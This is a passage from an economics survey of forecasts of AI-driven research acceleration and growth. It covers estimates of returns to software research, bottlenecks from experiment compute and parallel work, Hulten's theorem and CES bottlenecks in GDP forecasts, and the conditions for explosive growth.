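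The last estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes that depend on scale supplied 2,700-fold of it, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from the other changes. If researchers found most of their past gains because they kept getting bigger machines, progress could be much slower with a fixed stock of chips. But an innovation that saves little compute in training could still greatly reduce the compute needed to run a model, so this estimate isn't a direct measure of $r_E$ either.

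### Testing the Pareto tail

The capability returns are further from the threshold, but they depend on the assumption that the lengths of research tasks have a Pareto tail. If they do, the index $k$ should be about the same wherever the fit begins, but it rises in both of METR's datasets, so neither looks like a Pareto tail over this range. In METR's tasks, $k$ is 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour, 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. In METR's data on programmers' real work, it rises in the same way, from 0.86 to 1.25 to 1.87.

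The rise could mean that very long tasks are rarer than a Pareto tail implies. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate a growing share of the remaining work, and Tadepalli's estimate would be too cautious. But the rise could also mean that the data are missing long tasks, in which case $k$ is too high. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that it expects to take eight hours or more, and it asked the programmers to supply issues that would take at most two hours.

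Under a Pareto tail, the index for hours of work should be exactly one less than the index for the number of tasks, because long tasks contain more hours. METR's tasks above four hours have an index of 1.74 by number, which implies 0.74 by hours, but Tadepalli's direct estimate by hours is 1.31. The higher estimate suggests that the sample is missing its longest tasks, although with only 15 tasks, chance could explain some of the gap.

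With the other inputs at their baselines, the capability condition holds when $k$ is above 0.38. An index of 0.74 gives capability returns of 1.9, and even 0.52 gives 1.4. Tadepalli also reports an index of 1.34 for GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, but warns that it counts tasks instead of hours. Subtracting one gives 0.34, which would put capability returns at 0.9. Most of these occupations are far from AI research, so this is only a weak reason to doubt the condition.

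A check that doesn't use task lengths gives a similar answer. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The remaining share fell from 99 to 74 percent, a rate that would halve it in a year, whereas Tadepalli's method implies a fall of 92 percent a year. If software again accounts for 46 percent of the improvement, the capability returns are about 0.96 on Anthropic's figures. Two measurements from one company, five months apart, are not conclusive, and automation may have sped up since. But they suggest that the capability condition is less secure than a baseline of 3.45 implies.

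### Models with a single research quantity

Most earlier models don't distinguish between doing more tasks and doing them with less compute. They assume that AI has already taken over all the research and that better software increases the number of AI researchers in proportion. Research input $R$ is then proportional to $A$, and the law of motion becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

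Progress accelerates if $r=\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. This is Tadepalli's efficiency condition with $\eta=1$, and the capability condition disappears because there are no human tasks left. The central estimates of $r$ are mostly above 1, but three of the five published ranges include values below it:

| Source | Field or method | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of AI software | – | 1–4 |
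| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, heavily adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research input by the number of papers in each field. This misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that combines OpenAI's staff and compute spending. Training efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year and this measure of input grew at about 1.15, which gives an $r$ of 0.96. The measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value of $r$ could be higher.

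Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from a different estimate for computer vision and adjust it step by step:

| Step | $r$ after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency relative to the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the initial training | 4 |
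| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments are far larger than the difference between the final estimate and the threshold. Davidson and Houlden say their results depend heavily on guesswork, and they set the range of 0.4 to 3.6 by multiplying and dividing 1.2 by three. It's therefore not very reassuring that their estimate and Tadepalli's are so close.

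Even if $r$ is above 1, it doesn't determine how fast progress will accelerate. Chan and colleagues use the average values from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. In the same equation, software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, which no real computer could achieve, so the equation must fail before then.

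A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, although duplicated work should keep the speedup below twofold. With $\lambda=0.6$ and the same $r$, a tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

Davidson and Houlden use that lower $\lambda$ and also limit how good software can get in their model. They consider an AI system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and assume this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Their simulations give a roughly 60 percent chance that at least three years of total AI progress then happen within a year, and a 20 percent chance that at least ten years do.

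Most of that acceleration comes from the initial jump. At the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. Software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so a constant eightfold speed-up in software delivers four years of total progress in one year even without further acceleration. The model also lowers $r$ as software approaches its limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, or after a roughly 50-fold improvement if the limit is ten orders of magnitude away.

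The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, relies less on $r$. It starts with the time human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without help. In its median forecast, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligent research in eight months. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives a 20 percent chance of faster progress.

All models with a single research quantity imply that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have much effect on the world.

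Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, take this objection further. In their model, an AI agent is like a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. Let $b$ be the fraction of possible improvements within the agents' reach, and let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be the search effort of people and agents, adjusted for how quickly each finds improvements. The fraction of improvements still to be found is

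$$b\,e^{-(x_H+x_A)}+(1-b)\,e^{-x_H}$$

Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the improvements. An agent effort of 3 leaves 43 percent of all improvements unfound, as does a human effort of 0.84. Doubling the human effort reduces the remainder to 18 percent, but doubling the agent effort reduces it only to 40 percent, because the agents had already found nearly everything they could. In this model, each new generation of AI brings rapid progress that soon runs out. The feedback loop sustains itself only if each doubling of the AI's time horizon leads to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon.

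Cunningham and Shetty draw some of their evidence from a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One human contribution, a new optimiser called Muon, cut the training time by 21 percent, while two improvements found with AI cut it by about 1 percent each. These results date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger models should find improvements that are harder to find.

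Their distinction between easy and deep improvements also exposes a weakness in Tadepalli's model, which represents all of AI technology with a single number. If recent efficiency gains came mostly from easy improvements, the past ratio of efficiency growth to research growth will overstate future returns. Tadepalli replies that the apple-picking model is also incomplete, because it treats AI labour as abundant and so leaves out the cost of running the agents.

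### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending at a leading laboratory goes on compute. If labour and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and the supply of compute is fixed, the number of AI systems enters with an exponent of only one third, which cuts every estimate of $r$ to a third of its value. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their central estimates are then below 1.

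Davidson and Houlden also use a Cobb-Douglas function, but they cut $r$ by only a quarter for this reason, from 4 to 3. They argue that frontier-size experiments matter most, and that laboratories haven't been able to run more of them in the past either. If so, the historical record already shows how fast software improves when the number of these experiments doesn't grow. The disagreement is large enough to decide the outcome, since cutting $r$ to a third of its value at that step, with the other steps unchanged, would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5.

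However, if only large experiments matter, Whitfill and Wu's data suggest that researchers are very poor substitutes for experiments, so no number of AI researchers could make progress much faster. Even at an elasticity of 0.83, the lower end of Forethought's range, unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

A limit of 30 on the speed-up rules out an explosion in the strict sense, because ideas keep getting harder to find after the speed-up has reached its maximum. Progress can still accelerate sharply for a short time. If it immediately becomes 30 times faster and $\beta=1$, the pace returns to its starting level once software has improved 30-fold. That improvement takes about six months, compared with 22 months at a steady pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

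Researchers may also find ways to need fewer large experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and that better methods could extend this. More efficient algorithms don't remove the compute limit by themselves, because a laboratory that makes training more efficient will also train more powerful models, and experiments at the new frontier will need as much compute as before. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each group makes. That would test how strongly compute limits progress more directly than any of the historical data.

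### Many researchers at once

The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work but puts no limit on the benefit of adding researchers. At $\lambda=0.5$, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be a limit. However many engineers join a robot factory, its productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

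Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, which rises as people develop better tools for dividing up work and combining the results. There are then three possibilities:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as research input, the usual condition on $r$ still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
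- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so past growth rates can't show which case applies. The limit on parallel research would start to matter only when AI increased the number of researchers very quickly. In Tadepalli's model, it would add a third condition, that the amount of research that can happen in parallel must also grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

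Faster thinking avoids part of this problem. Davidson and Houlden calculate that having 30 copies of every researcher would speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8, while making each researcher think 30 times faster would speed it up by a factor of 5.5. But an AI that thinks faster still has to wait for its experiments. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every new generation took that long to train, there could be at most four generations a year, and progress could accelerate only if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

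Laboratories can reduce the wait by improving an existing model after its initial training. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, although gains used this way don't make the models more capable. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which some software progress goes into faster training, and their broad conclusions held.

AI systems could coordinate more easily than people. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

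Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. Fixing the time matters because a longer project would also use up the easy improvements, making it hard to tell how much progress slowed because the agents worked in parallel and how much because new ideas became harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

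## The effect on GDP of automating a fixed set of tasks

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on GDP leave out research. They start with a list of ordinary tasks that AI can speed up, such as answering customers' questions or writing code, and estimate how much more the economy could produce if those tasks became cheaper. The calculation doesn't include AI making further improvements easier to find, so it predicts a one-time gain in the level of GDP.

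### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem says that if an activity accounts for a share $s$ of GDP and becomes $g$ percent more productive, GDP rises by about $s\times g$ percent, provided the improvement is small. If bookkeeping is 2 percent of GDP and becomes 5 percent more productive, the same books take about 5 percent less labour and equipment, which frees resources worth about 0.1 percent of GDP. In a competitive market those resources earn what they would add to output anywhere else, so GDP rises by about 0.1 percent whether they go into more bookkeeping or something else. The elasticity of substitution therefore doesn't affect the gain from a small improvement, just as it didn't in Benjamin Jones's laboratory.

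Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to forecast the effect of AI on TFP over ten years. The forecast multiplies four numbers together. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
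| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of these tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The first row accounts for a factor of three in the difference between the estimates. The lower figure comes from a study of which tasks a language model could make much faster. The higher figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP.

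Both figures in the second row start from research on computer vision, which found that at current costs AI was worth using in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises it to about 50 percent after ten years. Their assumption is more plausible, since a fixed 23 percent implies that AI gets no cheaper.

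For the third row, Acemoglu averages a 40 percent gain among professionals doing writing tasks and a 14 percent gain among customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel add a 56 percent gain among programmers, and they use 25 percent for customer service because the gain grew to about that size after a few months. Treating all of these gains as cost savings slightly overstates the savings, because a worker who handles 25 percent more customers an hour lowers the labour cost per customer by 20 percent.

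The higher estimate is probably too high for the AI tools in those experiments, which date from 2023 or earlier, because it combines the broadest measure of exposure with savings from tasks that suit AI especially well. Today's systems can do far more, so both estimates are too low for them. Across the range of inputs that Aghion and Bunel consider reasonable, the formula gives between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year.

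Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the late 1990s. These figures are somewhat higher than their main estimate, as one would expect, because they include any new products and inventions that the technology made possible. Both periods of faster growth ended, and Aghion and Bunel expect the gain from adopting AI in ordinary production to end too.

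### Adjusting for bottlenecks within a job

Anthropic applies Hulten's theorem to its usage data in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index. Claude estimates how long each task in a sample of conversations would take a person with and without AI, and the company weights the time savings by wages. This gives 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years. If labour receives two thirds of income, that corresponds to roughly 1.2 points of TFP growth, because part of the rise in labour productivity comes from firms buying more equipment.

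Claude doesn't always succeed, and people have to check its work. Scaling each saving by the task's success rate lowers the estimate to 1.2 points for people using the Claude app and 1.0 for firms that connect Claude to their own software.

Anthropic then adds bottlenecks by combining the tasks within each occupation with a CES function, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose a teacher spends a fifth of the working week preparing lessons, and AI makes the preparation ten times faster. The teacher's productivity rises by 58 percent at $\sigma=1$, but by only 22 percent at $\sigma=0.5$, because faster preparation is then a poorer substitute for classroom teaching, which AI has not sped up. Across the economy, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the estimate from 1.8 percentage points to 0.7–0.9, while an elasticity of 1.5 raises it to 2.2–2.6.

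Reliability matters less when there are bottlenecks. Adjusting for success rates at $\sigma=0.5$ lowers the estimates only to 0.8 points for the app and 0.6 for firms' own software. If classroom teaching limits a teacher's output, it makes little difference whether AI prepares lessons ten times faster or six times faster.

The result is more sensitive to which tasks are counted than to how easily tasks substitute for one another. Anthropic counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cut-off it chose because it reproduces the company's earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Counting every task that appears at least 15 times would give about 5 points a year. The bottlenecks apply only within occupations. Anthropic adds up the occupations with Hulten's theorem, so a shortage of nurses doesn't limit the benefit of faster hospital administrators.

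### The limit for large gains

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when improvements are large, because an activity's share of GDP changes as it gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti derive what replaces it. They divide the economy's tasks into a group that AI improves and a group that it leaves alone. In a CES function, the share of GDP that goes to group $j$ is

$$s_j=\alpha_j\left(\frac{Y_j}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

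where $Y_j$ is the group's output and $\alpha_j$ its weight. Nobody can observe the weights, but statisticians do measure shares of GDP, and the equation allows one to replace the other. If AI multiplies the output of a group with share $s$ by $m$, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

$$\left[(1-s)+s\,m^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

For a small improvement this gives the same answer as Hulten's theorem. If $\sigma$ is below 1 and $m$ grows without limit, the second term in the bracket disappears and leaves

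$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. At $\sigma=0.5$ the exponent is 1, so unlimited productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by a factor of $1/0.98$, or about 2 percent. The gain would be 0.9 percent at $\sigma=0.3$ and 6 percent at $\sigma=0.75$. Hulten's theorem also gives a gain of about 2 percent, but for only doubling software's productivity.

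The 2 percent share comes from an industry category, so it leaves out programmers at banks and hospitals. Including them would raise the gain roughly in proportion. A more important limitation is that the example holds the list of tasks fixed, when software with unlimited productivity would surely take on work that it doesn't do today.

Jones and Tonetti also consider a much larger set of tasks: all cognitive work that someone could do remotely with a computer. They assume this work accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. Unlimited productivity in these tasks raises GDP by 19 percent at $\sigma=0.3$ (their draft says 18) and by 50 percent at $\sigma=0.5$. At $\sigma=0.75$, GDP more than triples. The elasticity matters little for software because the gain is small either way, but for cognitive work it determines whether the gain is comparable to a good decade of growth or large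 enough to transform the economy.

By the same formula, GDP would fall by 15 percent at $\sigma=0.5$ if an attack or a failure destroyed 90 percent of the output of software, whereas an unlimited improvement in software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. Charles Jones argues more generally that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, for instance if someone used a powerful AI to hack the financial system.

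Jones and Tonetti apply the same exercise to the past, asking what would have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. In their baseline, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. Machines would have done their limited set of tasks so cheaply that their share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, and further improvement would have been worth very little.

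With $\sigma=0.5$ instead of the preferred 0.3, the loss is 134 percent, so TFP would have fallen. To fit the data at that elasticity, people's productivity at their tasks and general efficiency together must decline by at least 0.9 percent a year for seventy years. This is hard to believe, so either the elasticity is lower than 0.5 or the automation history, which came from a language model, includes too much automation.

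### Where the freed workers go

The 50 percent gain from automating cognitive work rests on the odd assumption that the displaced labour, half of the country's total measured by pay, stays idle while the people who wire houses and look after patients carry on as before.

A laboratory with a fixed budget instead spends the savings on the tasks that remain. Each of them gets $1/(1-s)$ times as much input as before, which is 1.5 times when $s$ is a third. A CES function has constant returns to scale, so output rises by another factor of $1/(1-s)$, and the two gains multiply:

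$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\times\frac{1}{1-s}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

That is where the research formula gets its larger exponent. At $\sigma=0.5$ and a one-third share, unlimited productivity multiplies GDP by 1.5 with everyone else's work unchanged, and it multiplies research progress by 2.25. The gap opens up gradually as the improvement gets larger:

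| Improvement in a third of the tasks by cost | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=0.5$, other inputs unchanged | $\sigma=0.5$, freed spending moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 2-fold | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 10-fold | 2.15 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 100-fold | 4.64 | 1.49 | 2.04 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.5 | 2.25 |

An economy probably falls between the last two columns, because displaced workers can move to other human tasks but can't replace capital such as buildings and lorries. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of GDP. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as existing workers, the labour on those tasks doubles while capital stays the same. At $\sigma=0.5$, GDP then doubles. Some displaced workers would be worse at their new jobs and others would stop working, so GDP would at most double until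 firms invest in more capital.

Anthropic's adjustment for bottlenecks also holds fixed the time that the teacher spends on each task, so productivity rises by only 22 percent at $\sigma=0.5$. If the teacher can use the spare hours for more teaching, the gain is 34 percent. With time moved in this way, the gain would be 22 percent only at $\sigma=0$, when every lesson needs exactly the same preparation as before. People can usually move their time between the parts of their job, so Anthropic's lower estimates of 0.7 to 0.9 points apply to jobs in which tasks can't substitute for each other at all.

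Investment adds to the gain in the longer run. *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) models the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, firms choose whether to use a person alone, a person with AI, or AI and equipment without a person. Workers can change occupation, and firms invest until capital earns its usual return.

In the main simulation, Australian GDP rises by 29.8 percent over roughly two decades. About a third of that comes directly from higher productivity in individual tasks. This direct contribution is around half a percentage point a year, between the estimates of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel. The rest of the increase comes from extra capital and from people and firms moving to different work. Consumption rises by only 16.2 percent because the extra capital has to be paid for. Consumption is a better measure than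 GDP of how much better off Australians would be.

Lennox and Dixon find that varying the elasticity of substitution within an ordinary range has only a modest effect on their results. This makes sense when AI improves tasks by moderate amounts. If other inputs stay unchanged, doubling productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by 14 percent at $\sigma=0.3$ and by 26 percent at $\sigma=1$. The elasticity matters far more if productivity in that third grows without limit, because the GDP gain then approaches 19 percent at $\sigma=0.3$ but is unbounded at $\sigma=1$. Their results depend more on how unevenly AI's benefits fall across tasks. The increase in GDP roughly doubles when a few tasks are assumed to gain enormously, instead of most tasks gaining by similar amounts.

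### A higher level and a faster rate

The factor of 1.5 applies to the level of GDP and the factor of 2.25 applies to the speed at which technology improves, so the larger factor for research doesn't show that research is the better use of AI.

Suppose TFP has been growing by 1 percent a year and AI makes all research 2.25 times faster. TFP growth rises to 2.25 percent. After one year the economy is only 1.25 percent ahead of where it would have been, while an economy that automated cognitive work would be 50 percent ahead as soon as the change was complete. Faster research takes

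$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{0.0225-0.01}\approx 32\text{ years}$$

to catch up.

This assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. With the moderate value $\beta=1$, research takes about 51 years to match the 50 percent gain. It never matches the gain if $\beta$ is 2 or more, and the estimate for the whole economy is 3.

For small improvements, however, the comparison can favour research. Research is about 3 percent of the economy, so Hulten's theorem implies that a 10 percent rise in its productivity raises GDP by 0.3 percent. But each year's discoveries stay useful in later years, and firms other than the inventor benefit from them. If research drives all TFP growth and $\beta=3$, the same 10 percent rise eventually makes TFP 3.2 percent higher, about ten times the increase the theorem implies. A forecast such as Aghion and Bunel's, which they describe as excluding the automation of ideas, therefore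 can't include research simply by adding it to the list of tasks.

### Broad automation or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work would be worth much more than using the same technology to automate research. They are responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who all single out scientific progress as one of AI's greatest benefits. Erdil and Barnett agree that automating research would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they dispute how much of growth comes from research.

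Erdil and Barnett's evidence starts with growth accounting. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, of which TFP contributed 0.8 points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to private research, and they add another 0.2 points for public research. Research therefore accounts for half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth. Extra capital accounts for about half of labour productivity growth, and better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

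Research's share of growth is probably more than a fifth, because firms keep adding capital partly because better technology makes it worthwhile. If we credit research with that investment, at the textbook rate of 1.5 points of long-run growth for each point of TFP growth, its contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.6 points, or nearly a third of total growth.

Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they put at roughly five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. They calculate that the effect of research would be only about 0.3 percent even if it drove all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assumed. In a LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them repeats the point and adds that they aren't claiming technology matters less than other things. Technology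 also depends on factories, infrastructure and people outside research who put inventions to use.

These elasticities compare equal percentage increases, though, and the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A given number of AI workers therefore increases research labour by a far larger percentage than it increases labour overall. The table assumes that AI workers are as good as people at any job, that researchers account for 5 percent of labour and supply two thirds of research input, and that equipment is unchanged. The figures for research are the eventual gains.

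| AI workers added, relative to the human workforce | Spread across the economy | All in research (elasticity 0.12) | All in research (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 100% | 52% | 28% | 84% |
| 1,000% | 322% | 53% | 189% |

Whether AI workers are worth more in research or in broad automation depends on how many there are. The first few are worth more in research, even with Erdil and Barnett's own low elasticity. Once AI labour is abundant, broad automation is worth much more because research has run into diminishing returns. Constant elasticities aren't reliable as far as the bottom row, but the change in order doesn't depend on exact numbers.

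Companies may not follow that order, because an inventor captures only part of a discovery's value. Erdil and Barnett give this as a reason to expect AI companies to earn most of their revenue from ordinary work.

They also doubt that research will be easy to automate early. A US government survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. In their judgment, only six of these need abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do everything a medical scientist does, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

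That is a good argument about *full* automation, but research can speed up well before then. If the 14 tasks were equally important, people now did all of them, and AI could do an unlimited amount of the six, medical research would be about three times faster at $\sigma=0.5$. Medical research is also a hard case for automation. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why companies might automate AI research before other remote work. If the first capable AI workers are expensive to run, their owners will use them to replace the most expensive people, and AI researchers earn very high salaries. AI companies know this work better than any other and have records of it to train on. Few regulations require a person to do it. Mistakes also do less harm than they would in surgery, since a researcher can try many ideas and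 keep the best one.

The same reply suggests that governments may care less about GDP than about military and industrial strength. A country might automate research on weapons, chips and cyberattacks first, even if automating office work would add more to national income. The reply also criticises Erdil and Barnett for considering feedback in AI software but not in chip design.

A commenter there adds that past automation of programming is weak evidence about the future, because AI has only recently become good at programming and many organisations have yet to adopt it. Erdil and Barnett had cited the modest effect of programming tools on science as a sign of strong bottlenecks. The commenter also objects to measuring the value of AI by economic output, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it added to GDP. Erdil and Barnett's claim about elasticities could be correct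 without settling whether AI's greatest benefit will come from research.

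## Growth forecasts when production and research are both automated

Automation makes a country richer, and a richer country can afford more machines and research, which make further automation easier. Forecasts that model this loop across the whole economy differ widely. One paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti includes a scenario in which growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 and another in which income becomes infinite before 2060.

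### Steady automation and steady growth

Aghion and colleagues wanted to explain why two centuries of automation hadn't made growth speed up or pushed people's share of income towards zero. Their model keeps both stable if machines take over a constant fraction $x$ of the remaining human tasks each year. People then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and in the long run output per person grows at the rate

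$$g=\frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year produces 2 percent annual growth without any other technical progress. The share of tasks done by people halves about every 70 years but never reaches zero.

Capital's share of income stays stable because the growing number of automated tasks offsets the growing abundance of machine work. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, a unit of capital does one unit of work a year, and the capital stock stays at three times annual output. Capital's share is then $a^2/3$, where $a$ is the automated share of tasks. That is 27 percent when machines do 90 percent of the tasks. It never rises above a third, so people receive at least two thirds of income even when they do a tiny fraction of the tasks.

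### The conditions for explosive growth

If machines can do every production task, human labor no longer limits output, and output is proportional to capital. Suppose each dollar of capital produces 35 cents of output a year, the country invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by $0.2\times0.35-0.05$, or 2 percent a year. If technology doubles what each dollar of capital produces, capital grows by 9 percent a year. The growth rate keeps rising as long as technology improves, but if technology improves at a steady rate, output is still finite at every date.

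Infinite output in finite time needs stronger feedback, through research. Aghion and colleagues show that this can happen even with some human work left, if tasks multiply together ($\sigma=1$). With $\alpha$ as capital's share in production, $\kappa$ (kappa) as its share in research and $\beta$ as the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, growth explodes if

$$\frac{\kappa}{(1-\alpha)\,\beta}>1$$

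Better technology raises output, and some of that output becomes new capital, which raises output again. This is why $1-\alpha$ appears in the denominator. The extra capital also speeds up research, but each new idea is harder to find.

Charles Jones estimates that $\beta$ is 3 for the whole economy. At that value, if capital's share in production is one third, growth would explode only if $\kappa$ exceeded 2, but $\kappa$ can't exceed 1, its value when research is completely automated. If capital's share in production rose to 80 percent, growth would explode once $\kappa$ passed 0.6. The more production is automated, the less research machines must do for growth to explode, and vice versa.

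When tasks are complements, capital's share falls as capital accumulates unless machines keep taking on new tasks. Forecasters therefore can't put a fixed share into this condition and have to explain how fast machines will take on new tasks.

### What machines have contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on a history of American automation. They published the newest version of *Past Automation and Future AI* as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November 2026, but the estimates below come from the March 2026 draft unless another version is named.

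They split TFP growth into two parts:

$$\text{TFP growth}=b+s_K\,d$$

The baseline $b$ is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general gain in efficiency. The gap $d$ is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The gap is weighted by $s_K$, capital's share of income.

For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the calculation goes as follows:

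1. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. People lost 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks to machines each year. At $\sigma=0.3$, concentrating on fewer tasks should by itself have raised labour productivity by $1.7/0.7$, or 2.4 percent a year.
3. That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for the baseline.
4. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must account for about 1.3 points. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, which puts the gap at about 3.6 points a year.

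The baseline of −0.1 percent means that people and general efficiency together contributed nothing. This is less surprising given that official TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

The 3.6-point figure is a minimum only if the tasks that machines take over had used at least as much labour as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. People are slow at arithmetic, for example, so it once occupied many clerks. If machines instead took over tasks that employed few people, fewer workers moved to other tasks, and the method overstates how much that movement raised productivity. The true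 gap could then be smaller than 3.6 points.

Across the five industries they study, the minimum gap runs from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. The results are sensitive to both of the uncertain inputs, as the figures for private business show:

| | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=0.3$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.3$, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
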